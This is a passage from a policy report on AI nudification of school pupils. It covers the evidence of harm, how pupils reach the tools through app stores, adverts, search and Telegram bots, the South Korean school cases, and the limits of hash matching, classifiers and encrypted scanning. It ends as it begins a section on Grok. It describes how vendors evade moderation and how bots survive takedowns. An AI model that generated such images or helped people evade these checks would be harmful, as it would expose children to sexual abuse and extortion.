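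Research on related crimes offers some evidence of the harm. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that children who suffer sexual extortion commonly show trauma symptoms, including helplessness and suicidal thoughts, and that researchers have linked a number of suicides to it. People whose real abuse images circulate also often have post-traumatic symptoms. A fake can be used for extortion just as a real picture can, so the extortion findings apply fairly directly to a child who is being blackmailed with one. The findings on real abuse images apply less well to a pupil whose photo has been nudified, because abuse survivors are also recovering from the abuse itself.

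Evidence of lost schooling comes mostly from individual cases. At Westfield, girls described the humiliation of sitting in lessons with the boys who had made the pictures. A middle school in Louisiana expelled one victim for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fakes of her and her friends. No one knows how many other victims stay at home for a week or change schools without saying why.

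Many teenagers expect the images to reappear. A 13-year-old boy told Thorn that everyone would see such a picture and that "it will never go away". He was imagining the situation, but his expectation is reasonable because a picture can spread far beyond one group chat within hours. Report Remove gives some protection, because participating companies can use its hashes to block new uploads, but it doesn't remove copies already saved on classmates' phones.

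### "No one gets hurt"

In a Common Sense Media survey, 23% of teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content agreed that it is less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt", while 52% disagreed and the rest took no side. The statement covers all such content, including pictures of cartoon characters, so someone thinking of a cartoon could agree with it and still be appalled by a fake of a classmate. In the same group, 82% wanted it to be illegal to make such content of anyone without permission, so at least some of the 23% must also have wanted this.

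Thorn asked the more relevant question, whether deepfake nudes of real people harm the person shown. 84% said yes, and the other 16% said no or that it depends. The 84% figure measures opinion and can't prove that the harm is real. But the sceptics' reasons deserve an answer. Their most common reason was that the picture is fake. A 16-year-old girl argued this well, saying that once everyone knows it is a deepfake, the panic goes away because it isn't your body.

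Her argument depends on everyone knowing that the picture is fake. Pictures circulate without labels, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the foundation's own experts can often recognise an AI image only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. A pupil who receives the picture from a friend of a friend lacks that knowledge. The victim would have to convince every viewer, including people she will never meet, that the picture is fake.

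Even if a girl could convince everyone that the picture was fake, she would still know that boys in her class had wanted to see her naked, had made a picture of it and had passed it round, and she would still have to sit next to them. In the Internet Matters survey, 55% of teenagers thought it would be worse for someone to create and share a fake nude of them than a real one. Their reasons included having no control over the picture and not knowing who had made it. These are opinions about an imagined event, and people who have been through either might rank them differently. But they show that many teenagers think the harm lies in what was done to the person, whether or not the body is hers.

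The harm is harder to identify when a boy makes a picture and shows it to no one. If the girl never finds out, she suffers no distress. He has arguably still wronged her, much as someone who secretly watches her through a window wrongs her even if she never notices. She also bears a risk she did not choose, because the picture could get out if he loses his phone or a friendship ends.

Philosophers have defended a more careful version of the harmlessness claim, but it applies only to images of invented children, and a nudified classmate is a real child. Moen and Sterri argued in 2018 that sexual material involving no real child may not be harmful in itself and might even divert some people from abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues discuss this argument and reject it for AI-generated CSAM, partly because users may move on to worse material.

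### Who a tester should test for

An audit that tests a tool only on photographs of adults, or only on men, misses the cases where most of the known harm occurs. Even a test with equal numbers of men and women can understate how often the tool fails. A hypothetical tool that blocks 99% of attempts on photographs of males and 90% of attempts on photographs of females would fail 5.5% of the time in an evenly split test. If 97% of the people targeted in real use are female, it would fail 9.7% of the time, nearly twice as often.

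A tool may protect children by first recognising that the person in the photograph is a child, which should be easiest with a child of seven and hardest with a girl of sixteen who looks twenty. Good results with young children would therefore be weak evidence that the tool protects secondary school pupils. Vendors should publish failure rates separately for each sex and age group, with teenagers as their own group. Boys need a separate figure because an average dominated by girls would hide a tool's failures on boys, and an extortionist needs only one convincing picture.

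## How do pupils find the tools?

Pupils seem to find nudification tools in much the same places as other apps. The 24 young people in Thorn's 2024 survey who had made images with these tools described easy access through their phones' app stores, search engines and social media, but the sample is too small to show which route matters most. A 17-year-old quoted in Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* describes "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over", but this refers to how easy the tools are to use, not where teenagers find them.

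Most of the evidence on how pupils find the tools comes from adults who searched for them themselves. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) combined more than a hundred sources into a map of the trade. The vendor of a dedicated tool needs a way to reach customers, such as an app store, an advertisement or a search engine. A vendor with a website also needs a web host, a payment processor and often a sign-in service. Well-known companies supply all of these services, and several ban nudification in their own rules.

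### App stores

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American non-profit, published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. Its researchers searched both stores for nudify apps by name and function, tested dozens of the top results and added others from a list supplied by CNBC. They used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. As 38 were in both, there were 64 different apps. The count includes apps that went no further than showing a woman in a bikini, so not all 64 could make a nude.

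Google's rules already banned apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. Apple relied on a general ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and on anything "just plain creepy". Both companies had reviewed and approved the apps despite these rules.

In April the Tech Transparency Project looked at whether the app stores lead people to the apps. For *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, it ran seven searches on new accounts and tested the first ten results of each. About 40% of the apps tested in each store could show a woman nude or barely dressed. The search bars also suggested terms that led to more of these apps. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for such an app, in a space that Apple itself sells.

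The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes the test closest to a pupil's experience. In October, researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, ran 14 searches and tested the first 15 results of each. By then both companies' app stores had blocked the most explicit search terms, but ordinary phrases about photo and video editing still produced results. The accounts could download 135 apps with nudification features, and both companies showed them advertisements for more.

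Parental controls helped only partly. With the controls on, the boy could still download 24 of the apps from Apple and 51 from Google, according to the Guardian's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). The controls depend on age ratings, which depend on what developers declare about their own apps. Google told the researchers in April that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store, but developers still fill in the rating form.

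These three counts do not show a trend, because the researchers changed the search terms and the number of results each time. The January apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue, and the October apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in lifetime revenue. Numbers that large must include some very popular photo editors. Because the totals cover all uses of the apps, they indicate how many people have access to the capability but not how many have used it.

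Many of the tools are ordinary face-swap apps, mostly advertised as a way to make friends laugh. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 of these apps and found that 109 could produce a fake nude. Another 16 refused some attempts but not others, and only 30 refused every attempt. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator (*Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*) that the underlying AI models were not designed to prevent this, and that neither the developers nor the stores had taken the necessary precautions. A boy may therefore have a working tool on his phone before he thinks of misusing it.

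Some developers seemed surprised by what their apps could produce. One in Poland told the Tech Transparency Project that its clothes-fitting app "should not behave in this way" and released a stricter version the same day. A developer in Tokyo, who had built his app on another company's image model, said he had no idea it could produce such extreme content. Both could have found out by running the researchers' test, which needs only a few artificial photographs. Others disputed the standard. One company said its filter had worked properly in allowing a bikini picture, because it did not consider swimwear sexual content. That position is reasonable for a shop selling swimwear, but much less so when the user has uploaded a photograph of a classmate.

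A second group of developers hides the function. In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites, many disguised as everyday tools such as language tutors, which showed some users a hidden generator after installation. According to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026), Apple answered that the apps had complied with its rules at review and that the developers had later replaced the content. If so, even a strict check before approval could not have caught them.

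### What the stores removed, and what came back

| Investigation | What researchers found | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January 2026 | 55 apps at Google, 47 at Apple | 31 by Google, 28 by Apple |
| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | 20 of 49 apps at Google, 18 of 46 at Apple | 7 by Google, 15 by Apple |
| Face-swap test reported by Indicator | 109 of 155 apps | 43 by the two companies |
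| Tech Transparency Project, October 2026 | 135 apps open to a 13-year-old | Some, number not given |
| WIRED, November 2026 | More than 400 linked apps and websites | 19 apps by Apple |

The figure of 43 comes from Indicator, which gave the companies its list, and the figure of 19 comes from Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). In every case, the removals followed a warning from outsiders. Most of the counts date from soon after publication, so they may miss later removals.

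Bonifield (2026) reported for The Verge that Apple had restored two of the 28 apps it removed in January. Another app left Google's store in the summer and returned with a higher age rating and a note about partial nudity. Two apps that stayed available had produced nudes in January but produced nothing more explicit than bikini images in April. Google's rules arguably still forbid this, but it is a real improvement for anyone whose photograph is used. Removing an app from a store also doesn't affect copies already installed, and the removed apps still worked on the test phones in October.

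Apple and Google say they prohibit these apps and act when they find them. Apple blames developers who add the feature after review. Three days after the Tech Transparency Project contacted it in October, Apple changed its rules to name "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened those on hidden features. Google said it had suspended apps and restricted related searches.

The companies also take up to 30% of what users spend inside the apps. For the January apps, that comes to at most $35 million over the apps' whole lifetime, shared between two of the richest companies in the world, which seems too little to explain why they left the apps up. For the October apps, the same calculation gives almost $1.2 billion. A company may be more reluctant to delete one of its store's best sellers than an obscure app, and might do better to make the developer fix the best seller.

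In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Chiu wrote that the companies had been on notice for almost a year about processing payments for unlawful purchases, and gave them 28 days to respond. Apple told TechCrunch that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of the story, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

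### Advertising

Vendors also pay to reach people who were not searching for a tool. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans ads for nudification and in June 2025 announced new technology to detect them. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, from the publication Indicator, counts more than 25,000 such ads on Meta's platforms in 2025. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* reports at least 11,336 more from February 2026 onwards.

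Meta eventually removed 85.7% of that second group, but removing an advertisement after it has run does little to limit its effect. Meta told Indicator that criminals keep adapting their tactics to get past moderation, and there is good evidence that they do. Patane, in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a study for the research company Graphika, found that vendors had replaced plain descriptions with hints and censored pictures, and often advertised web addresses that looked harmless.

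But at least 5,909 of the 11,336 advertisements, just over half, promoted web addresses or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Adaptation can't explain why these ads ran, because Meta could have caught them with a list of the reported names.

Meta sells advertising in China through about a dozen approved agencies, which may partly explain how pupils find the tools. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* traces more than 7,600 advertisements to one of these agencies, GatherOne. Researchers could trace them because EU law requires platforms to disclose who pays for an advertisement. They also tested the apps GatherOne promoted and confirmed that the apps could nudify women. At least two dozen of the agency's Facebook pages kept advertising after Meta removed some of their material.

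The same investigation cites a Reuters report that Meta does not act immediately when its automated systems flag these agencies' accounts. Reuters also found internal estimates that about 19% of Meta's Chinese revenue, more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta replied that it takes "aggressive steps" against such apps and can penalise advertisers or close their accounts. GatherOne said it had stopped accepting new accounts for nudification and face-swap services.

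Meta's checks have missed even material that is illegal everywhere the company operates its main business. Campaign for Accountability's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) counts 332 advertisements containing AI-generated CSAM, most of them made from photographs of children. Most of the advertisements promoted AI apps, many of which could nudify people. TikTok has also run advertisements for similar apps, according to Business Insider's *TikTok ran ads for AI apps that let users undress strangers* (2026).

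None of these figures measures how many pupils saw an advertisement. Some of the advertisements targeted adult men, and many people who scroll past one will never install anything. But a single vendor can depend heavily on advertising. One site got 90% of its traffic from Instagram ads, according to the headline of 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*.

### Search engines and social media

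A pupil who has heard of nudification can find a tool through a search engine. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online harm, tried three obvious searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing. Each produced at least one route to a tool within the first 20 results, and on Bing the first result was a tool every time. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports that these were ordinary results, not advertisements. Google also carried paid results for such tools in 2024.

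In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 American states asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to warn users about search results for these tools and steer them away. Ding and colleagues quote their complaint that the search engines offered links to the tools and even articles ranking them. Patane found that vendors' promoters had tried to appear in search results by planting pages on government and university websites, which search engines tend to rank highly.

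X's large share of posts about the tools probably overstates how many customers it supplies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 410,592 mentions of the tools between June 2020 and July 2025, over 70% of them on X, but many came from automated accounts. Patane describes one network of about 45,000 accounts that had promoted a single vendor since April 2025. The posts he checked got little or no response, so they probably brought in few customers.

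Medeiros and colleagues found a different kind of promotion on forums, where users posted links to 54 commercial tools. On the more technical forum, experienced users also taught newcomers, although a pupil with a ready-made app doesn't need such lessons. These experienced users were connected with 56.3% of the cases in which a member went from asking for images to making them.

### Hosting, sign-in and payment

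Vendors with their own websites rely on companies that most customers never notice. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos's joint investigation with Indicator in July 2025, examined 85 sites and their source code. Amazon and Cloudflare, which store web pages or deliver them to users, appeared to serve 62 of them. Customers could sign in to 53 of the sites with a Google account, which saves a pupil from creating a password and may make the site look more respectable than it is.

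Lakatos estimated the trade's turnover at about $36 million. Ten leading sites together had more than ten million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator, but one person can make many visits, and most visitors are presumably adults. Vendors pay commissions to people who bring them customers. One vendor claims to have generated $2.6 million for its partners, but Patane could not verify this.

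Vendors take payment by ordinary cards, digital wallets and cryptocurrency. Lakatos found some using PayPal, Coinbase, Mercuryo or Telegram, directly or through an intermediary. The 47 attorneys general also wrote to payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and American Express, asking them to find and drop such sellers without waiting for complaints. Paying is probably harder for a fourteen-year-old than for an adult, but it did little to stop boys in Almendralejo, who paid ten euros, and an app with a free daily allowance requires no payment.

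### Would the tools simply move?

The main objection to putting pressure on these companies is that the trade moves elsewhere, and there is plenty of evidence that it does. When a large forum banned a group devoted to sexual fakes in 2018, many members joined a dedicated site. Ding and colleagues report that when a platform for sharing AI models banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another platform. Medeiros and colleagues found forum users sending one another to private messaging apps and temporary file stores, which are less moderated.

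The traffic figures also suggest that customers move between vendors. Visits to the ten leading sites rose by about 400,000, or 4%, in six months. One prominent site received roughly a million more visits than its earlier monthly average. If it is among the ten, the other nine must have lost about 600,000 visits between them. Customers may have switched because a competitor closed, raised its prices or changed its address, but the figures don't show which.

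The site that the forum's users moved to eventually closed too. It had more than 650,000 users in May 2025, when a service provider cut it off permanently and it lost its data. Some people see only the copies that survived the ban on models of real people, but Medeiros and colleagues see the ban as proof that a hosting company can act effectively and measure the result. These views can both be right, because the copies survived but a newcomer would no longer find them in the obvious place.

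That is more likely to stop a pupil acting on a whim than an adult who trades images on a forum. The adult will follow a link to a new site, learn to run a model at home or use a bot inside a messaging app. The pupil doesn't know earlier customers who could tell him where the vendor went, and each extra step gives him time to lose interest or think better of it. Some pupils will persist, and just one of them can share a tool with his whole class.

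The companies have also not yet tried very hard. Removing a list of apps after a journalist calls is a poor test of what a store could achieve by checking every image app before approval and again after updates. An advertising network that still accepts known offenders is likewise a poor test of what refusing them could achieve. The case for acting on stores and advertising therefore seems stronger than the record of removals suggests, at least for schools. The case for acting on hosting and payment firms is less certain, because pupils who use apps from the main stores may never visit a vendor's website.

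To check whether Apple's new rules move the trade elsewhere, researchers could repeat the October test with the same searches and accounts, and ask pupils in the same year where they found a tool. If fewer apps worked but just as many pupils reported making images, the trade would have moved, most likely to messaging apps or general-purpose image tools.

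## What part do messaging apps play?

Pupils can make fake nudes on a messaging app by using a bot, a program they message as they would a friend, and can then share the pictures on the app. The company that runs the app can see much more of the bots than of the sharing. Anyone selling nudification through a bot has to advertise it to strangers, so the company can find the bot by searching its own service. Pictures that pupils send each other are private, and on some apps the company can't open them.

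Most of the evidence on hosting concerns Telegram. The app has more than a billion monthly users and allows groups of up to 200,000 members and channels with unlimited audiences, according to *Harassment As Infrastructure*, a report by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms.

### The South Korean school cases

In August 2024, a South Korean broadcaster exposed a Telegram chatroom where university students shared fake sexual images of female classmates, DW reported. Police found one group chat whose 1,200 members also shared addresses and student IDs, according to Fortune (2024). A web page listing affected schools and universities drew three million views within days, and the president called an emergency cabinet meeting. Student councils in and around Seoul urged pupils to take down photos of themselves, The Korea Times (2024) reported.

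Nobody knows how many schools had victims. Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* repeats a figure of more than 500 schools and universities. When ABC News published *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*, about 800 students had come forward, but the circulating lists of schools had not been formally verified, and some schools may have been listed because of a rumour alone.

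In the police figures, which are more reliable, teenagers were the largest age group among both suspects and victims. Korean police count ages in ten-year bands, so "teenagers" here means people aged 10 to 19.

| Period | Who police counted | Teenagers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Victims of deepfake sex crimes | 315 | 59.8% |
| January to mid-October 2024 | Suspects in deepfake sex crimes | 381 | 80.4% |
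| November 2024 to October 2025 | Suspects in deepfake sex crimes | 895 | 61.8% |

The Star (2024) gives the victims' ages. The Phnom Penh Post reports 474 suspects in 2024, including 71 children aged 10 to 14, whom Korean law exempts from criminal liability. Over the following twelve months, police caught 3,557 people in a nationwide crackdown on all cybersex crime, according to The Korea Herald.

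Publicity greatly increased the number of reports. Police received 921 reports of deepfake sex crimes between January and 14 October 2024, and 476 of them came after the first crackdown began in late August. The rate rose from about two reports a day to about ten. Most of the extra reports must have come from people who would otherwise have kept quiet or had only just found out, because boys did not start making five times as many fakes within a week. The rise in suspects calls for the same caution. Police caught about 40 teenagers a month for deepfakes in 2024 and 75 a month in the following year, but they were also looking harder, under a wider law.

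### What changed in South Korea

Before the scandal, the law covered only fakes made "for the purpose of dissemination", according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). A boy who said he had made a picture only for himself had a defence. In October 2024 parliament removed the need to prove intent, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025).

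Telegram changed as well. Korean police had complained that it ignored their requests for account information, and they opened an inquiry into whether the company had abetted the crimes. French police had arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, that August. By the end of September, Durov had changed the company's policy so that investigators could obtain phone numbers and internet addresses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Accelerate Deepfake Sex Crime Investigation... "Started Communication with Telegram"*. Telegram also promised the Korean media regulator zero tolerance of illegal deepfakes.

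Korean police now solve more of these cases. NPR reported a 2023 arrest rate of 48% for fake sexual material. During the later crackdown, police solved 1,462 of 1,827 deepfake cases, or 80%, according to Financial News. If the two rates measure the same thing, as they seem to, this is the clearest improvement in the Korean record. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Telegram's cooperation, because police also assigned more officers to these cases.

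*As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) reports that foreign messaging services and other platforms answered 58% of 26,697 police requests for data. The figure covers all foreign companies, so Telegram's own response rate could be higher or lower. An official at the media regulator said that overseas sites rarely comply with requests to remove content. The regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block a site, but the original content stays online.

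Cases have continued. Seoul Shinmun's *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반이 10대…해외 서버·SNS 유포망 집중 수사* (2026) reported in June that police had caught 1,506 suspects in a crackdown on online sexual violence, 46.9% of them teenagers. In December a school expelled a pupil over fakes of a teacher and other pupils, according to The Korea Daily's *Deepfake Crime* (2026). Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in Seoul, told the forum Jung covered that many young suspects had treated the pictures as entertainment among friends and said they had not realised it was a serious offence. Suspects have an obvious reason to say so, but if some of them mean it, harsher penalties will do little to deter them, and schools would do better to explain the law beforehand.

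### Inside sixteen groups and channels

AI Forensics studied eight Italian and eight Spanish groups and channels from 22 December 2025 to 10 February 2026. The researchers found them by searching for communities that trade intimate images and following the links posted there. They collected 2,788,751 messages from 24,671 active accounts. All but 19,102 of the messages were Italian, so the total provides very little evidence about Spain.

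Nudification was a small part of the conversation. The word "deepfake" appeared in 170 messages and the Italian and Spanish verbs for undressing someone in 777, together about one message in 3,000. Most of the trade was in other intimate material, much of it apparently real. Yet AI Forensics found that nudifying bots were the most sought-after and most advertised services. Both findings can be true because the groups' members mostly repeated requests for pictures and only sometimes discussed how to make them. Keyword counts also miss slang and advertisements posted as images.

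AI Forensics describes the groups' members as mainly young men who post pictures of girlfriends, former partners, acquaintances and influencers. The study contains no evidence that many members were pupils, but some of the images showed teenage girls, and sellers advertised archives of CSAM. The groups matter to schools mostly because a boy can learn about a bot there, and a classmate's picture can reach thousands of strangers.

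The researchers recorded only a hash of each file and never downloaded a picture. The hashes showed that 72% of the Spanish content had also appeared in the Italian groups, although only two accounts posted in both countries. Thirteen of the sixteen communities were private, so newcomers needed an invitation, and one of those had 27,000 members. If outsiders can use hashes to track copies through a group like that, Telegram can too.

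Members of the larger Italian groups increasingly moved their exchanges to private messages, a shift AI Forensics tentatively links to recent scandals and police action. Telegram closed several groups, but they reopened under the same names within hours.

### Why removed bots come back

Jarvis, of the British research organisation the Centre for Information Resilience, explains how a bot can return so quickly. He spent two weeks in June 2026 reviewing public bots and the posts and websites connected with them, without uploading any photographs. He found that the bot is typically just a shopfront. The program that controls it, the customers' credit balances and the AI model that makes the pictures are on computers elsewhere, where Telegram can't delete them.

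When Telegram removes such a bot, the vendor loses its name and menu, but customers can find the replacement through a permanent website or a pinned message. Some vendors number their bots in sequence. Users earn credits for bringing in others, so they have a reason to share the new address. Some bots may be resellers that pass each request to a larger supplier. Jarvis considers this plausible because different bots share menus, prices and error messages, but he does not claim to have proved it.

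In every product Jarvis reviewed, the advertised models showed female anatomy, so vendors evidently expect their customers to target women and girls.

No reliable count of users exists. Jarvis cites a 2024 WIRED investigation that found at least 50 bots whose displayed monthly user counts added up to more than four million. The true number of people could be much lower, because one person may use several bots and vendors benefit from looking popular.

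### Telegram's reply

Telegram told AFP that it strictly forbids sharing non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, according to The Star's *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram* (2026). It also said its moderation prevents mass distribution better than that of the "very large" platforms, which have extra duties under EU law. AI Forensics' *Networks of Abuse, No Accountability* (2026) reports that more than 80 organisations want Telegram classed as one of those platforms and want the EU to ban nudifying bots on Telegram.

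Telegram's own safety page listed 24,954,440 groups and channels blocked in 2026, of which 394,655 related to CSAM. Digital Watch's *Millions use Telegram to create AI deepfake nudes as digital abuse escalates* reports that moderators removed nearly a million posts in 2025 for breaking the ban on deepfake pornography. Telegram gives no separate figure for nudification bots, which would be the most useful one here.

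Removal figures measure effort, so a group that closes and reopens four times adds four to the total, even if the abuse stopped for only a few hours each time. A better measure would be how long a removed bot takes to regain its users, which only Telegram could calculate, from its own records.

Fortune (2024) reported that Telegram has checked public images against hashes of known CSAM since 2018 and also began using the Internet Watch Foundation's list in December 2024. Removals following the foundation's reports then rose from 162 in the second half of 2024 to 1,336 in the first half of 2025. The rise may be due more to a better reporting route than to an increase in abuse. But Telegram describes the automatic check as covering public images, which would leave out a private group of 27,000 people.

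In April 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into how Telegram handles child sexual abuse material (*Investigation into the provider of Telegram*, 2026). Telegram denied the accusations. It said it had "virtually eliminated" the public spread of such material and feared a wider attack on platforms that defend free speech and privacy, according to V2 Radio's *Ofcom investigating alleged sharing of child sexual abuse material on Telegram*. Privacy is a serious argument when it concerns private messages, but a weak one for keeping a bot that anyone can use, because removing the bot exposes no one's correspondence.

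### How pupils pass the pictures on

Pupils share AI-generated sexual images on the apps they already use. Common Sense Media asked the 341 teenagers who had shared AI-generated sexual content, or knew someone who had, how teenagers they knew shared it. Disappearing posts, such as Snapchat or Instagram stories, were the most common answer (55%), followed by private group chats (48%) and one-to-one messages (45%). Respondents could choose several answers.

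These figures cover all AI sexual content, and only 44% of the group said any of it showed themselves or people they knew. The order of the three channels may be different for school cases, because a boy might post a cartoon character in a story but share a fake of a classmate only in a group chat. The survey can't show whether this happens.

Among teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 43% of those aged 13 and 14 said a friend or acquaintance had sent or shown it to them, compared with 29% of those aged 15 to 17. Age limits on the tools would not stop an older friend from making this content and sending it to a 13-year-old.

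A disappearing post can protect the person who made it. Thirty pupils may see it before a teacher hears of it, and by then there may be nothing left to report. The disappearance also gives a false sense of safety, since any viewer can save a copy.

### What software can recognise

The kind of hash determines which copies hash matching can find. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash records the rough pattern of light and dark, and two pictures count as copies if their hashes differ in no more than a set number of places. It can therefore match a picture that someone has shrunk or saved in another format.

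Both kinds of hash matching miss a fake that a pupil made this morning, because its hash isn't on the list yet. The girl's original photograph won't be on the list either, since it is an ordinary picture. If the pupil runs that photograph through the same tool again, the generated parts may differ enough to need a new hash.

Hashes become useful after somebody reports an image. Late in 2025, blackmailers targeted a British secondary school with AI-made abuse images of its pupils. The Internet Watch Foundation classified 150 of the images as CSAM and stored their hashes so that participating companies could detect them if they appeared online, according to Jarvis. That could keep the images from reappearing for years, but only on services that can access them. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and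 deepfakes.

A classifier is an AI model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a new picture is to be abuse material. Its error rates depend on the score at which its operator sets it to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures. Results from a vendor's own test set may also not carry over to school cases, where the software would have to tell a girl of 17 from a woman of 19.

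Where the operator puts the classifier matters at least as much as how good it is. Suppose that a share b of all pictures is illegal, that the classifier catches a share s of those, and that it wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The share of its alarms that are correct is then:

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

A classifier that is nearly useless across a large messaging service can be excellent on a nudification bot, because a much larger share of the bot's pictures are illegal. A hypothetical classifier might catch 90% of illegal pictures and wrongly flag one in a thousand innocent ones. On a service that carries a billion pictures a day, of which one in a million is illegal, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 illegal pictures and wrongly flag about a million others, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged pictures would be illegal. On a nudification bot where half the output is illegal, it would catch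 450 of the 500 illegal pictures in every thousand and wrongly flag, on average, less than one.

### What encryption hides

End-to-end encryption hides the content of messages from a company such as WhatsApp, but the company can usually see which accounts are in contact, when they write and who belongs to a group. It would not be able to tell from that information whether a chat contains AI-generated sexual images.

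Despite Telegram's reputation for encryption, only its optional "secret chats" between two people are end-to-end encrypted. Content in ordinary groups, channels and bots is readable on the company's servers. *Where Privacy Shields Predators*, from NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, lists encrypted private groups, lax moderation and easily accessible bots among the reasons AI-made CSAM spreads on Telegram. Lax moderation explains the spread through groups and bots better than encryption does.

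To check pictures on a fully encrypted service, a company would have to drop the encryption or check them on the user's phone before the app encrypts them. The second method is called client-side scanning. Apple announced a version in 2021 for photos being uploaded to its online storage, and abandoned it the following year after strong objections from privacy researchers. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order services to look for abuse material even in encrypted messages, and supporters and opponents have argued about it ever since.

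### Should companies scan private messages?

Child-protection groups point out that the depicted child has privacy too, and loses more of it each time someone forwards the picture. Once a girl has reported a fake, public platforms can use its hash to block it, but the hash has no effect in the encrypted group chat where her classmates are sharing the picture. Matching messages against a list of hashes need not reveal anything about the messages that don't match, so on this view other users give up very little privacy. Without matching, detection depends entirely on children, many of whom don't know the picture exists or are too ashamed to tell anyone.

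Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation answer that the safeguard is the list of images the system checks for, which users cannot inspect. A phone that checks for abuse images could later be made to check for political cartoons, and the company running the system may have no lawful way to refuse. These groups also argue that encryption protects children, such as a teenager with a violent parent who needs to ask for help in private. A classifier looking for new material would also flag pictures that sixteen-year-olds take of themselves and send willingly, because those can also be CSAM in law. Strangers would then review private pictures of the people the system is meant to protect.

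The child-protection case for scanning private messages is strongest for known images, while the privacy objection is strongest against classifiers, which look for new ones. A fake nude of a classmate is new when it first spreads and becomes a known image only if someone reports it. Hash matching in private chats would miss it in the first hours, when most of the class sees it, and classifiers would produce false alarms on the scale worked out above. Scanning would therefore help schools mainly by stopping later copies. That benefit is real, but it looks too small to justify checking everyone's messages when companies have yet to try simpler measures properly. The benefit would be much larger against adults who trade known recordings of abuse, and someone could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion in that case.

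### What companies can do without scanning

Telegram could begin by treating each returning bot as part of one continuing operation, as Jarvis recommends. Moderators can recognise these operations by their repeated menus, payment wording and backup addresses. Jarvis also recommends removing posts that advertise several bots at once and letting users report nudification specifically, instead of as pornography. Payment firms and web hosts could act on the same evidence, and none of these measures requires anyone to open private messages.

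Reporting works even under end-to-end encryption, because the recipient's phone has already decrypted the picture and can forward it to the company. Only one pupil needs to report it. If each member of a group of twenty had a 5% chance of reporting, and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. But friends influence each other's decisions, and a boy who fears losing the whole group will probably stay silent. Companies could help by promising that nobody in the chat will learn who reported, and by acting fast enough to make reporting seem worthwhile. US law already requires many platforms to remove reported nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours.

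On-device warnings use a classifier to detect probable nudity in a picture. The phone blurs the picture and asks the child whether to view it, but doesn't report it to anyone. Apple already offers this for children's accounts. Because the software looks for nudity rather than copies of known images, it can catch a new fake, and a false alarm adds only one tap. The warning won't stop a boy who wants to look, but it might make another boy pause before he forwards the picture. It also gives a girl who receives a fake of herself a moment's warning and a route to help. Some privacy advocates worry that a government could later order the same software to report what it finds. Companies could ease that worry by letting outside experts inspect the code and confirm that nothing leaves the phone.

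## What did the Grok episode show about mainstream image tools?

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, anyone on X could ask it to alter a photograph. Within days, users had made millions of sexualised pictures with it, many of real people and some of minors. They did not need a dedicated tool, technical skill or payment.

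Grok answered publicly from its own account on X. A user could write to it under a stranger's photograph, and the altered picture appeared in the same thread. One public message was enough to make and spread a fake, which had previously taken four steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists these as finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it.

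### From the summer of 2025 to mid-January

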